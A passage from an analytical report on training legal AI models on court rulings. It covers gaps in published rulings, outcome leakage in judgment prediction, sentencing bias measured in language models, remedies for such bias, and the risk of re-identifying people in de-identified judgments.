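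It is also unclear how many rulings would be enough. North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous German state, had 210,406 decisions in its public database in February 2026. The state does not know what share of its rulings that is, and a paper for its parliament (Landtag NRW (2026)) says nobody can give a general figure for the share AI applications would need.

China came much closer to full publication. From 2014 the Supreme People's Court required courts to upload their rulings to a central website, China Judgments Online, which held more than 166 million by July 2026. Wu and Yang (2026), in *Missing Cases in China's Courts*, describe a way to estimate how many are missing. Each division of a Chinese court numbers its cases in order, so gaps in the published numbers reveal unpublished cases. The method comes from the Second World War, when statisticians estimated German tank production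 from the serial numbers on captured tanks. In its standard form, the estimate is

total cases = m + m/k − 1

where k is the number of rulings found and m is the highest case number among them. If researchers find 40 rulings from one division and the highest number is 200, they estimate 204 cases, of which about 20% are online. The team checked its results against 110 known totals. The median error was 4.1% for criminal cases and 9.5% for civil and administrative ones.

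Between 2013 and 2018, Chinese courts published about 68% of criminal cases, 57% of administrative cases (often disputes between citizens and government agencies) and 40% of civil cases. Courts in Xinjiang and Tibet often published much less than those on the coast. CAIL2018, the large dataset of Chinese criminal cases, dates from this period, when the published record of such cases was fairly full.

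Publication then fell sharply, as the table shows. The South China Morning Post and the newsletter Pekingnology reported the court's figures for 2020 to 2023. The 2025 figure comes from the court's work report, and the 2024 figure is calculated from the 13.3% growth given there.

| Year | Rulings posted on China Judgments Online |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 19.2 million |
| 2021 | 14.9 million |
| 2022 | 10.4 million |
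| 2023 | 5.1 million |
| 2024 | About 9.7 million |
| 2025 | 11.0 million |

The court gave three reasons for the fall: the website was hard to use, rulings revealed too much private information, and mass downloading by third parties was a security risk. Published rulings in cases against the government became especially scarce. Courts published 854 of the more than 670,000 administrative rulings made in 2022, according to the Tsinghua law professor He Haibo in Pekingnology's *Tsinghua law professors call for renewing open access to China's court judgments* (2023).

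Courts have also removed old rulings. More than 600,000 criminal rulings disappeared from the site between 2020 and 2021, and Wu and Yang describe the deletions as somewhat ad hoc. Two developers who downloaded the site a year apart could therefore have trained their models on noticeably different sets of Chinese criminal rulings.

China's top court also runs a public database of about 5,300 cases that it has approved as guidance for judges. These cases are cleaner training material than ordinary rulings, but they show how the court wants judges to decide, which may differ from how judges usually decide.

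### Facts written after the decision

A court writes the facts section of a ruling after reaching a conclusion, and selects the facts it needs to justify that conclusion. In Verrin's case, the appeal court's reason for shortening the sentence was his confession, so it recorded that he confessed on the day of his arrest. A court that wanted to uphold the fourteen-month sentence might have emphasized the keys he took from a colleague's locker and left out the date of the confession.

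Most systems for legal judgment prediction take facts like these as their input. Medvedeva and McBride (2023) argued that relatively few studies in the field really predict future judgments, because forecasting an outcome means using only material that existed before the decision, such as the claim form and the defendant's response. A model that works from the finished ruling is identifying the outcome instead, since the text still reflects the decision even with the final order removed.

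Medvedeva and colleagues (2021) trained models on documents from before the European Court of Human Rights gave its judgments. These models performed worse than models trained on summaries from the judgments. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) gives two possible reasons. The earlier documents do not give away the result, but they may also lack information that the court later relied on.

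Courts rarely release such documents in bulk, so Watson and colleagues instead looked in finished rulings for language that reveals the outcome. They took 13,253 decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which contained 33,158 separate claims, and trained models to predict whether each claim succeeded, failed or ended some other way. The input was a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts, written by a language model that had been told to leave out the outcome. Even so, at least one of two human experts found revealing language in about a quarter of the test claims.

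The best model was a simple classifier that counted three-word phrases. The researchers used a language model to mark phrases that revealed the outcome, such as "claimant failed to". It marked 200 of the 5,000 phrases, and the researchers tested the classifier with and without those 200. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of a model's F1 scores for the three outcomes, which counts the rare outcome as much as the common ones. A perfect score is 100.

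| Test | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained and tested on all phrases | 62.3 |
| Same classifier, with the 200 phrases removed from the test claims | 60.9 |
| Classifier retrained without the 200 phrases | 61.6 |
| Classifier trained on the 200 phrases alone | 56.1 |
| Law PhD students given the same summaries | About 51 |

The 200 phrases alone were enough to beat the law students, who specialized in employment law, so that result is little evidence of the classifier's legal ability. But removing the phrases before training lowered its score by less than one point, and Watson and colleagues conclude that researchers can still use finished rulings for prediction if they check them for giveaways.

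This conclusion is probably too generous. The list of phrases was rough. A law professor who judged a sample of them without seeing the model's labels agreed with the model only 53% of the time. One of the supposed giveaways, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of an ordinary wage claim, which the claimant would have written on the original claim form. Other giveaways may have stayed in. More importantly, filtering out phrases cannot restore facts that the tribunal left out. The classifier scored 61.6 without 200 particular phrases, but that does not show it could forecast a case from the claim form.

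Lera and colleagues did forecast outcomes from earlier material. They used 835,190 filings and orders. At each filing, their system estimated the chances of a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss and a settlement, using the documents filed so far, the outcomes of similar earlier cases, and the records of the judge and law firms. They excluded the document that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after its date. They trained the system on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest.

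Overall, 61% of the forecasts were correct. Always predicting that the plaintiff would lose would be right for 44% of the full sample, so the system learned something useful. When it gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right 95 to 97% of the time. Forecasts did not become more certain as the record grew, once the researchers took the length of the case into account. Business and intellectual property disputes were among the hardest to predict, and injury and other tort cases were the easiest.

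### Overturned and outdated rulings

Training also treats the recorded outcome as the right answer, even though it shows only what one court decided at the time. In Verrin's case, the district court imposed a sentence of fourteen months, and the appeal court reduced it to eleven. If a corpus includes only the first ruling, a model learns that a same-day confession has no effect on the sentence, and an outcome reward like LegalOne's gives no credit for the legally correct eleven months. If the corpus includes both rulings, the same facts have two conflicting answers, and nothing in the district court's text shows that its answer is wrong.

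Reversals are common enough to matter. The Supreme People's Court reports that in 2025 Chinese courts heard 8,728 challenges by prosecutors to rulings and changed the result in 3,992. These figures don't show the error rate of rulings in general, because prosecutors choose which ones to challenge. Chinese courts also acquitted 39 people on retrial in 2025 after wrongful convictions, down from 116 in 2021. The original ruling in each of those cases presented the defendant's guilt as a fact. Other wrongful convictions are never discovered, so data cleaning can't identify them.

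A higher court can also change the law long after a case has ended. In 1984 the US Supreme Court held in Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council that judges should accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. It overruled Chevron in 2024, in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo. American corpora still contain forty years of rulings that apply the Chevron test, and these far outnumber the rulings that reject it. A model that learns from frequency could easily treat the old test as current law.

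Deleting those rulings would create a different error by removing results that are still good law. In Loper Bright, the Court said that earlier decisions upholding particular agency actions under Chevron remain binding, although judges can no longer use Chevron to decide new cases. A developer would do better to add each ruling's later history to its text before training, and to catch newer reversals by retrieving from a database that tracks how later courts treated each ruling.

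### Attempts to fill the gaps

Some researchers are trying to model the steps that rulings omit. PDP-Bench (Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on prosecutors' discretion, including the value judgments it involves. *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the facts a court will find as something to predict, so that a system could then predict the judgment from them. Both need pre-judgment material, which courts and prosecutors seldom release.

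Most prediction systems ignore who is deciding, although two judges can read the same law differently. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions about individual justices using 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. Ten language models received the facts and a yes-or-no legal question, and had to predict how a particular justice would answer. Instead of the justice's name, they received a profile of the justice's earlier opinions on fourteen points of legal philosophy, such as natural law versus legal positivism.

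Without a profile, the models gave the majority's answer 91% of the time. They may have memorized how these public cases ended, or training on rulings, where the winning side's answer is the official one, may have taught them to treat that answer as the only one the law allows. With a profile, they predicted the dissenters correctly 41% of the time, up from 9%, but their accuracy on majority justices fell from 91% to 83%. Accuracy over both groups was 62%, compared with the 50% that the test's design guarantees without a profile. Profiles help, but they are far from enough to reproduce how a dissenting justice reasons.

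In Lera and colleagues' system, the combination of information about judges and lawyers and richer detail about the facts improved forecasts for cases that were already predictable. It added little for the unpredictable ones, where litigants most need help.

Modeling judges also requires knowing who wrote each ruling. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) used 18,937 rulings on where a child should live to study whether individual French appeal judges decide custody cases differently. French privacy law required strict pseudonymization of the data. Caixin's *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings* (2026) reports that many Chinese courts had begun replacing judges' names with "XXX" and hiding case numbers before the top court ordered them to stop in January 2026. Hiding case numbers also prevented researchers from using the serial-number method to count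 missing cases.

### When a skewed corpus is good enough

A developer could reply that a model does not need a representative sample to learn the law. Law students learn from appeal rulings chosen because they settle a hard question or state a rule well, not from a random selection of disputes. The German bias towards higher courts may even help a model find the ruling that established a rule, explain the rule or set out the arguments on each side, provided that the model or its user can check whether the ruling is still good law.

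The reply is persuasive for those tasks, but it fails when the question is how often something happens. An insurer valuing a claim needs to know about the cases that settled, and a tenant deciding whether to ask for a deposit back needs to know about the landlords who simply paid. A skewed corpus will mislead both, and adding more published rulings won't help.

Sentencing prediction falls in between. If a conviction is nearly certain and courts publish most of their criminal rulings, as Chinese courts did before 2021, past rulings are a reasonable sample of the cases the model will be used on. Published rulings would be a much poorer guide for an American defendant weighing a plea offer, because the bargaining that produces most US sentences rarely appears in published opinions.

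Even for learning doctrine, the reply holds only if the important rulings are public. That is doubtful for Chinese administrative law after 2021. It is also doubtful for fields of German law where most disputes end with an interim order, because such orders can never reach the Federal Court of Justice. In those fields, lower courts create much of the law that people live under, in rulings that few outsiders can read.

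## Sentencing disparities in rulings and in model outputs

Even a complete set of rulings would teach a model some patterns that the law does not support. One is sentencing disparity, where similar cases receive different sentences and no legally relevant factor explains the difference. Suppose a second man steals a car exactly as Verrin did, confesses on the same day and has the same record, but comes from a farming village. If the court gives Verrin eleven months and the villager thirteen, the extra two months are a disparity. Neither ruling would reveal it, since each gives lawful reasons for its own sentence. The pattern appears only when someone compares many rulings, and training a model on them effectively does this.

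### Inconsistency, bias and unequal accuracy

Researchers look for disparities in a model by running counterfactual tests like the one Kang and colleagues ran, but changing a legally irrelevant fact. A model is inconsistent if this often changes the predicted sentence, in either direction. It has a directional bias if the predicted sentence mostly changes in one direction, for example if it is usually longer for villagers. Its accuracy is unequal if its predictions are further from the courts' actual sentences for one group than for another.

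A model can have one of these faults without the others. If it adds two months to the sentences of half the villagers and takes two months off the rest, it is inconsistent but has no directional bias. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts 100 months for men and 200 for women when the courts gave both 150. That model is strongly biased against women but equally accurate for both groups, because every prediction is wrong by 50 months.

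### Disparities among human judges

The US Sentencing Commission's *Demographic Differences in Federal Sentencing* (2023) compared federal sentences from fiscal years 2017 to 2021, controlling for factors such as the type of crime and the offender's criminal history. Black men received sentences 13.4% longer than white men, and women received sentences 29.2% shorter than men. Such comparisons can control only for factors in the data, so some of the gap between women and men might come from unrecorded differences, such as caring responsibilities. Such comparisons can also understate a disparity if prosecutors bring heavier charges against one group, because a study that compares people facing the same charge will miss that difference.

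Some research on sentencing disparities in China concerns household registration (hukou), which ties each citizen to a home locality and has traditionally classed people as rural or urban. Jiang and Kuang (2018), whom Hu and colleagues cite, found that courts punished rural migrants to the cities more severely. Hou and Truex (2022) found ethnic discrimination in Chinese criminal sentencing.

Experiments avoid the problem of missing records by giving every judge the same file. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) describes one in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Their decisions depended partly on how sympathetically the file portrayed the defendant, which was legally irrelevant. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) cites another in which sentences rose or fell with the numbers on rigged dice. An influence like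 the dice makes sentences inconsistent without disadvantaging any particular group.

Outcomes can also depend heavily on who decides. Zambrano reviews a study of asylum rulings in which grant rates varied greatly with the judge, the date and the location of the court. A model trained on those rulings predicted outcomes accurately, but it relied more on those factors than on the applicant's credibility or the grounds for persecution.

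### How accuracy rewards a disparity

Suppose courts sentence equal numbers of urban and rural offenders, giving urban offenders 36 months and otherwise identical rural offenders 40. A model that ignores residence does best by predicting 38 months for everyone, which is wrong by two months every time, while a model that uses residence is never wrong. The table also shows the partial-credit reward from Kang and colleagues' method.

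| Offender | Court's sentence | Prediction and reward if the model ignores residence | Prediction and reward if it uses residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 36 months | 38 months; 0.85 | 36 months; 1.00 |
| Rural | 40 months | 38 months; 0.86 | 40 months; 1.00 |

Training on this reward therefore pushes the model to add four months for rural offenders. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the developer may not know that the courts treat the two groups differently.

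A more tolerant reward weakens the incentive. Under LegalOne's 10% margin, 38 months earns full marks against both 36 and 40, and a model here would gain nothing from using residence until the rural sentence passed 44 months. Real sentences vary around these typical values, however, so using residence would still bring a few more predictions inside the margin. Mid-training and fine-tuning have no margin. A model that uses the offender's residence can be nearly certain whether the next number is 36 or 40, while one that doesn't can do no better than give each a probability of one half.

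In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that fairness constraints can sometimes improve decisions. They studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that many US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Many people describe a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but the paper argues that they wrongly treat the model's original prediction as the best available baseline. This point is even stronger for sentencing, because the model that predicts 38 months is less accurate only as a forecast of what courts do. If both offenders deserve 36 months, the model is closer to the right sentence for the rural offender than the court was, although it is now too harsh on the urban one.

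### The JudiFair experiment

The largest test of these problems is JudiFair, a dataset that Hu and colleagues built from 1,100 Chinese criminal cases. They chose 65 characteristics, or "labels", that should not affect a sentence. Twenty-five concern the crime and the people in it, such as the defendant's gender, ethnicity or savings. The other 40 concern the procedure, including the judge's traits, the level of the court and whether the court broadcast the trial online. The labels have 161 possible values in all, and combining each value with each case gives 177,100 versions.

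Each version contains a short statement such as "Defendant is female", with the rest of the case unchanged. The team left out cases where the characteristic might be legally relevant. For example, they did not vary the defendant's occupation in bribery cases, because taking bribes is worse when the defendant holds public office. They told each model to act as a judge proficient in Chinese law and to give a sentence in months, without explanation.

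They tested 16 models released between January 2024 and January 2025, most of them small or medium-sized general models. Fifteen ran at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose the most probable next token every time. To measure bias, the team fitted this regression for each model and label:

ln(sentence + 1) = constant + α × changed fact + case effect + error

The changed fact is 1 if, for example, the defendant is a woman and 0 if the defendant is a man. The case effect is a separate number for each original case. It accounts for everything that stays the same between versions, so α measures only the effect of the change. Because of the logarithm, α is roughly the proportional change in sentence length. For Gemini Flash 1.5, α for women was 0.108, meaning their sentences were about 11% longer. A 36-month sentence for a man would become about 40 months for a woman.

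Most of the significant effects were smaller, at a few percent. With so many labels, some effects will look significant by chance. Using one value of each label as the baseline leaves 96 comparisons, so a 10% significance threshold should produce nine or ten false positives per model. The 15 models had between 12 and 39 significant effects, and the number was too high to be a coincidence for all but LFM 40B, which had 12.

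The team also measured inconsistency, the share of cases in which changing a label changed the sentence. The paper gives the average as "over 15%" in one sentence and "around 18%" in the next, but the unweighted average of the 15 figures in its results table is about 21%. Much of the difference comes from two models, DeepSeek R1-32B and LFM 40B, which changed their answers in more than half of cases. The other 13 average 15%. Some of the inconsistency is probably noise, because models can give different answers to identical prompts even at temperature 0. At temperature 1, which makes the choice of tokens more random, inconsistency rose to between 28% and 84%.

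Accuracy was unequal in 14 of the 15 models, but this is not fully separate evidence of bias. The team compared every version of a case with the one sentence the court actually gave. Because the models were usually too harsh, a change that lengthened a prediction also tended to make it less accurate. Mistral Nemo gave women longer sentences than men, and its errors for women were 5.2 months larger. It gave ethnic minority defendants shorter sentences than Han Chinese defendants, and its errors for the minority defendants were 6.2 months smaller. In both cases, the unequal accuracy largely reflects the same bias as the difference in sentence length.

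### Whether more accurate models are more biased

Hu and colleagues found that models with smaller errors had a larger number of significant biases, as the example of urban and rural offenders would suggest. The correlation was strong (−0.70, p = 0.004), but it comes from only 15 models and depends heavily on LFM 40B, which had by far the largest average error (111 months) and the fewest biases. When recalculated from the published results without LFM 40B, the correlation weakens to −0.42 and is no longer statistically significant.

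The correlation is also to be expected statistically, because random variation in an inconsistent model's sentences makes a real bias harder to detect. LFM 40B may therefore be just as biased as the other models. The paper says that randomness can mask bias, and the team found fewer significant biases when it raised the temperature.

More importantly, none of these 15 models predicted sentences well, and their average error was about 65 months. Models with errors this large have learned little about how Chinese courts sentence, so the results provide little evidence about models that have learned it well. The worked example is still a good reason to worry about models trained on sentencing outcomes, but JudiFair only weakly supports that concern.

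Model size, release date and country of origin had no clear effect on bias either. Most of the models tested are also well behind current ones, and the format did not let them reason before answering.

### Do the biases come from rulings?

Hu and colleagues conclude that the models' biases tend to mirror those of real courts. They write, for example, that models with a significant gender effect are generally more lenient towards women. Their detailed results don't fit this summary well. The table below shows how many models are listed with a significant effect at temperature 0.

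| Change to the case | Models giving a longer sentence | Models giving a shorter sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant is a woman instead of a man | 6 | 3 |
| Defendant is from an ethnic minority instead of Han Chinese | 2 | 6 |
| Defendant's household registration is in another province | 2 | 2 |
| A high court hears the case instead of a primary court | 11 | 0 |

Most of the listed models were harsher to women and more lenient to ethnic minorities, the opposite of what one would expect from the studies of human decisions. The gender study that Hu and colleagues cite concerned jurors in a child sexual abuse case, not judges passing sentence. The household registration results, which compare local people with people from another province rather than rural people with urban ones, are evenly split.

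The effect of court level is much easier to trace to rulings. Higher courts hear more serious cases, so published rulings from those courts tend to have longer sentences. A model that has learned this association may give a longer sentence when the court is higher, even if the facts are the same. This is still an error, but a model can learn it even if no court treated anyone unfairly.

Many models also reacted to a judge's savings or sexual orientation. Chinese rulings don't normally record these details, so the effects are very unlikely to come from rulings. One small model, LFM 7B, gave sentences about 40% shorter when the prompt described the judge as penniless. These reactions may come from the general web text in the models' training data, or from the strangeness of the prompt, since a model might treat the judge's bank account as relevant just because the prompt mentions it.

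To find out how much rulings contribute, a researcher would run the counterfactual test on a base model, then train one copy on rulings and another on the same amount of other legal text, such as statutes and textbooks. The researcher would then repeat the test on both copies. If the rural penalty grew only in the copy trained on rulings, and grew towards the gap found in those rulings, the rulings would be the likely cause. A third copy, trained on the same rulings with residence removed, would show whether removing it helps.

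No published study seems to have done this with real rulings. The closest is probably *InSaAF* (Tripathi, Donakanti and colleagues, 2024), which compared three versions each of two older models, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA-2 7B. The researchers left one version unchanged, fine-tuned another on legal questions that mentioned a person's region, religion, caste or gender, and fine-tuned the third on the same questions without those details. In a typical question, the model is given a section of the Indian Penal Code on murder and must decide whether it applies to a Marathi man who has planted a tree.

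Their fairness score is the share of questions for which a model gives the same answer for every identity. A model could get a perfect score by always answering no, so they combine it with an F1 score for correct answers:

combined score = 2 × fairness × F1 ÷ (fairness + F1)

A model that always answers no has an F1 score of 0, which makes its combined score 0. Fine-tuning raised the combined score of both models. But the researchers wrote the questions themselves, and the correct answer never depended on identity. The experiment suggests that fair training data can make a model fairer, but it doesn't show how training on unfair rulings affects a model.

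### Models trained directly on rulings

Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?*, tested how names affect a model's bail predictions. They reduced 10,000 cases from a collection of Hindi court documents from Uttar Pradesh to five keywords and two crime categories each, then trained a decision tree, a simple model that works through a series of questions about its input. They replaced Hindu names with Muslim ones and vice versa, and measured how much the predicted probability of refusing bail changed.

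The average gap was 0.237, where 0 means names made no difference. It was 0.48 in theft cases and 0.38 in dowry cases, but only 0.071 in murder cases and 0.054 in drug cases. The direction of the effect also varied. In a group of murder cases where the model had predicted that bail would be denied, Hindu names changed the prediction to granted more often than Muslim names did (69 times versus 53). In dowry cases where the model had predicted that bail would be granted, Hindu names changed the prediction to denied more often than Muslim names did.

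A decision tree has no associations with names before training, so it must have learned to react to them from the rulings. This makes the result better causal evidence than JudiFair, but as Girhepuje and colleagues say, it doesn't show that the courts were biased. Hindus are the majority in Uttar Pradesh, so the training data probably contained far fewer Muslim names, and the tree may have learned accidental patterns from them. The dowry comparison also rests on only three cases. A modern language model would process the full text and might rely much less on a name, or it might bring in associations from its earlier training.

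*Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* (2024) describes a test in which researchers replace the lower court's name in a Swiss case with another court's and measure how the model's prediction changes. If changing the name alone turns a likely dismissal into a likely success, the model is relying on that court's reputation instead of the facts of the appeal.

### Dialect, status and newer models

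A model can react to a person's background even when the prompt doesn't state it. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave language models short texts in either African American English or Standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked them to judge the speaker in a hypothetical trial. The models chose to convict about 69% of the speakers of African American English and 62% of the speakers of Standard American English. When asked to choose between life in prison and death for murder, they chose death for about 28% and 23%, respectively. These were general-purpose models, so the results are further evidence that a bias in sentencing need not come from court rulings.

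Liu tested five models from 2025 on a case in which the defendant, either a doctor or a receptionist, stole from patients. In earlier research, people had given the higher-status defendant a sentence about eight months longer. DeepSeek V3.1 gave the doctor about a year more than the receptionist. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the two versions of ChatGPT 5 gave the doctor between three months less and two months more, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers. Liu ran each prompt only ten times, so the small differences may be noise. A court might also lawfully punish the doctor more for abusing patients' trust, and the extra year would then not be a disparity.

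In the most recent large test, *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 frontier models act as jurors in controversial US criminal cases. Wu varied the defendant's background and courtroom statement, kept the base case the same, and collected 432,000 decisions. Emotional appeals sometimes backfired because the simulated jurors took them as a sign of guilt. Each juror's assigned political ideology also strongly affected the severity of the verdict. This means that the severity of a newer model's decision can depend a great deal on how someone sets it up. It is not evidence of a hidden bias, because a model told to play a conservative or a liberal juror would be expected to follow that instruction.

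All of these tests used general-purpose models. Developers of models trained on rulings could run the same tests, but legal benchmarks rarely measure fairness, so a model can score well without being tested for it.

### Deleting protected attributes

The simplest remedy is to delete protected attributes, such as ethnicity or residence, from the rulings before training, but other details that are statistically linked to the deleted ones act as proxies. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* points out that redaction can remove facts that explain a result while leaving proxies such as a postcode, employer or school.

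In the earlier example, offenders receive 36 months if urban and 40 if rural. If 80% of the rural offenders are manual laborers, compared with 20% of the urban ones, a model that sees occupation but not residence will predict 39.2 months for laborers and 36.8 for everyone else. Its average prediction is then 38.7 months for rural offenders and 37.3 for urban ones, so over a third of the original gap remains. The model also predicts 39.2 months for urban laborers, who received 36 from the courts. Each further proxy, such as an accent in a quoted statement or the name of a village court, would bring the gap closer to the full four months.

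Leaving race out of a model's inputs can do little to prevent racial disparities. The risk-assessment tool COMPAS does not use race as an input, but ProPublica reported in 2016 that it wrongly labeled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The company behind it replied that the scores were well calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Both statements can be true. If police rearrest one group more often, an imperfect score that is calibrated for both groups will usually produce more false alarms for that group. A developer therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters, even when race is not an input.

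Deleting an attribute from the rulings also makes a disparity harder to find. Testers can't check whether a model treats rural defendants differently without knowing which defendants are rural. A sensible compromise is to leave the attribute out of the training text but keep it in a separate file for testing.

### Training on swapped cases

Another approach is to add counterfactual cases to the training data. For every urban offender who received 36 months, the developer adds an otherwise identical case with a rural offender, and for every rural offender who received 40 months, one with an urban offender. Stated residence then no longer predicts the sentence, and a model given no other information will predict 38 months for everyone.

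This method works well for an isolated detail but less well for proxies, because the copy of a rural laborer's case still describes a laborer. In the example above, laborers would still average 39.2 months and others 36.8, as they did when the developer deleted residence. To remove that gap, the developer would also have to change the occupation and everything that goes with it, until the copies no longer resembled real cases. Swapping every detail linked to poverty might also teach the model to ignore facts that should affect the sentence, such as that someone stole food because of hunger.

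The method also uses the average of past sentences as its target. If the courts were right about urban offenders and too harsh on rural ones, every offender should receive 36 months, and the extra two months for urban offenders would be a new injustice. It is impossible to tell from the data whether this is the case, because they record only how the courts treated each group.

### Sentencing guidelines as the target

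A developer could instead train a model to apply official sentencing guidelines, which say how much each factor should add or subtract. Dai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Judicial Sentencing Prediction Based on Hybrid Models and Two-Stage Learning Algorithms*, came close to this with a formula for Chinese injury cases. In simplified form, it is:

sentence = starting point × primary factors × (1 + other factors + remainder)

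The starting point rises with the number of victims. Primary factors include being under 18 or playing a minor role as an accomplice, and other factors include a confession or an earlier conviction. If the result is outside the range the law allows, the formula moves it to the nearest limit.

The same structure can explain the sentences in Verrin's case. Suppose the starting point is ten months, the earlier conviction adds 40%, the confession takes off 30%, and the remainder is zero. The sentence is then 10 × (1 + 0.4 − 0.3), or eleven months. The district court gave the confession no weight, which results in 10 × (1 + 0.4), or fourteen months. Residence is not a factor, so it can't directly change the answer. A lawyer can check every step.

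Dai and colleagues tested the formula on rulings from 2019 to 2024, using a measure that ignores errors of up to 20% or two months, whichever is greater. They compared a version with a fixed remainder to one in which a small neural network sets the remainder for each case from factors the law doesn't specify.

| Method | Accuracy, minor injury | Accuracy, serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with a fixed remainder | 80.69% | 90.59% |
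| Neural network alone | 85.66% | 94.38% |
| Formula with a neural network for the remainder | 86.66% | 95.25% |

The formula predicts fairly well by itself, and adding the network improves it by about five or six percentage points. Some of that gain may come from lawful details that no guideline could list, and some from sentencing disparities, since the network is meant to account for whatever the guideline factors cannot. The paper includes no fairness test, so nobody can tell how much each contributes.

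Even the formula with a fixed remainder still reflects past practice. Its structure comes from the guidelines, but Dai and colleagues estimated the weights of the factors from rulings. If judges gave rural defendants less credit for confessing, the estimated weight for confession would combine how they treated rural defendants with how they treated others. A developer could avoid this by using the official weights, but the forecast would be less accurate.

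Guidelines can also introduce disparities. The factors in the Chinese formula include paying compensation and being pardoned by the victim. A wealthy defendant can more easily afford compensation, which may also secure the pardon. Guidelines also leave room for discretion. US federal judges must calculate a guideline range in every case, but the Sentencing Commission still found the gaps between Black and white men and between women and men.

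### Using models to expose disparities

A model that has learned a disparity can also help people find it. *Identifying biases in legal data* (Sargent and Weber, 2021) describes two models trained on criminal data from Cook County, Illinois, one to imitate a typical judge and the other to decide as a judge would under a chosen definition of fairness. The difference between the two models' sentences for each group estimates the disparity. This estimate depends on the chosen definition, so the method can show the consequences of each definition but can't determine what fairness requires.

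California's Racial Justice Act lets defendants challenge a conviction or sentence with statistical evidence of a racial disparity in similar cases. Preparing the statistics takes expertise that many defenders lack, and *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026) examines whether language models could help. Having a model analyze past sentences, while a court decides what the analysis proves, is much safer than having the model propose new sentences.

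Supporters of a larger role for models argue that they could make sentences more uniform. When Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the war crimes appeal, it followed precedent and, like the law students, ignored the sympathetic portrayal that had swayed the 31 judges. This is an advantage if sympathy is legally irrelevant, but the evidence comes from one simulated case and one older model. The inconsistency in JudiFair and the variation in Wu's simulated juries suggest that other models or prompts could do worse.

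A uniform model can also be biased. If it added four months to every rural offender's sentence and a whole country's courts used it, no defendant could get a fairer judge. But a model is far easier to test than a judge. Hu and colleagues did the equivalent, with 16 models, of sentencing the same person 161 times with one detail changed, which nobody could ask a judge to do. A developer who finds a bias this way can try to correct it before any court uses the model.

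In Ewert v. Canada (2018), Canada's Supreme Court treated this kind of testing as a legal duty for the prison service. It held that the service had broken the law by relying on risk assessment tools without checking that they worked for Indigenous prisoners, but it did not ban the tools.

How much a learned disparity matters depends on what the model is for. A defense lawyer advising a rural client needs to know that the local court will probably impose 40 months, and a model that predicted 38 for the sake of fairness would mislead them both. But a judge deciding the sentence needs a recommendation that ignores where the defendant lives. If a court uses a forecasting model to recommend sentences and judges follow it, new rulings will include the rural penalty, and developers who train on those rulings will have even stronger evidence that rural offenders get 40 months.

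## Re-identification of people in de-identified rulings

Many courts de-identify rulings before publishing them by removing or replacing details that point to a person. Re-identification is working out who a person in a de-identified ruling is. Direct identifiers, such as full names and addresses, can each identify somebody alone. Quasi-identifiers, such as a job or an accident date, are harder to deal with because each is harmless alone, but several together can single a person out. A defendant's village or occupation can reveal who the defendant is, and it can also be associated with a sentencing disparity.

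Language models add to the danger because they may infer a person's identity from details left in a ruling, reproduce a name from an unmasked copy in their training data, or attribute a crime to someone uninvolved. Careful masking makes identities harder to infer, but it does not address unmasked copies that developers have already used for training, and it cannot prevent false accusations.

### How a few details single someone out

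Suppose a court publishes a ruling about a road accident, invented here for illustration. The court replaces the names and the street but leaves in that the claimant is a veterinarian in her forties and the mother of twins. The ruling also names the court, which serves a district of 200,000 people. The expected number of people who fit the description is

people who fit = population × share with detail 1 × share with detail 2 × …

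| Detail left in the ruling | Share of the remaining people who fit | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the district | – | 200,000 |
| Woman | 1 in 2 | 100,000 |
| In her forties | 1 in 8 | 12,500 |
| Mother of twins | 1 in 50 | 250 |
| Veterinarian | 1 in 1,000 | 0.25 |

A result of 0.25 means that, on average, four districts of this size would together contain one such woman. The claimant is therefore probably the only one in hers. If the ruling left out her occupation, about 250 women would fit the description, but the court may need to mention it to explain how much income she lost.

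The formula treats the details as unrelated, which is only roughly true. It also assumes a reader who already knows which women in the district have twins, as a colleague would, whereas a stranger would have to find out. Evert (2025) points out in *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text* that this background knowledge is hard to quantify. Researchers can calculate the risk for a database whose contents they know, but for a ruling they have to ask people or models to try to identify the people in it.

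Experiments show that extra details make re-identification much easier. In one test, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) used language models to match two sets of posts about films by the same Reddit user. With the system set so that 90% of its matches were right, it found 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

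### Tests with human readers

The best-known figure on re-identification in court rulings comes from Switzerland. Kerstin Noëlle Vokinger and Urs Jakob Mühlematter (2019) built a database of 122,218 Federal Supreme Court decisions. According to Swissinfo's *Study finds Big Data eliminates confidentiality in court judgements*, they revealed identities in 84% of the judgments in less than an hour. Kettiger (2022) makes clear in *Stand der Anonymisierung von Gerichtsurteilen in der Schweiz* that the 84% covers only appeals against official orders on drug prices. The identities were those of drug companies and medicines, and the researchers could match the rulings with government data on the same drugs. The result shows that a public register can undo a court's masking, but it provides no estimate of the risk to private individuals.

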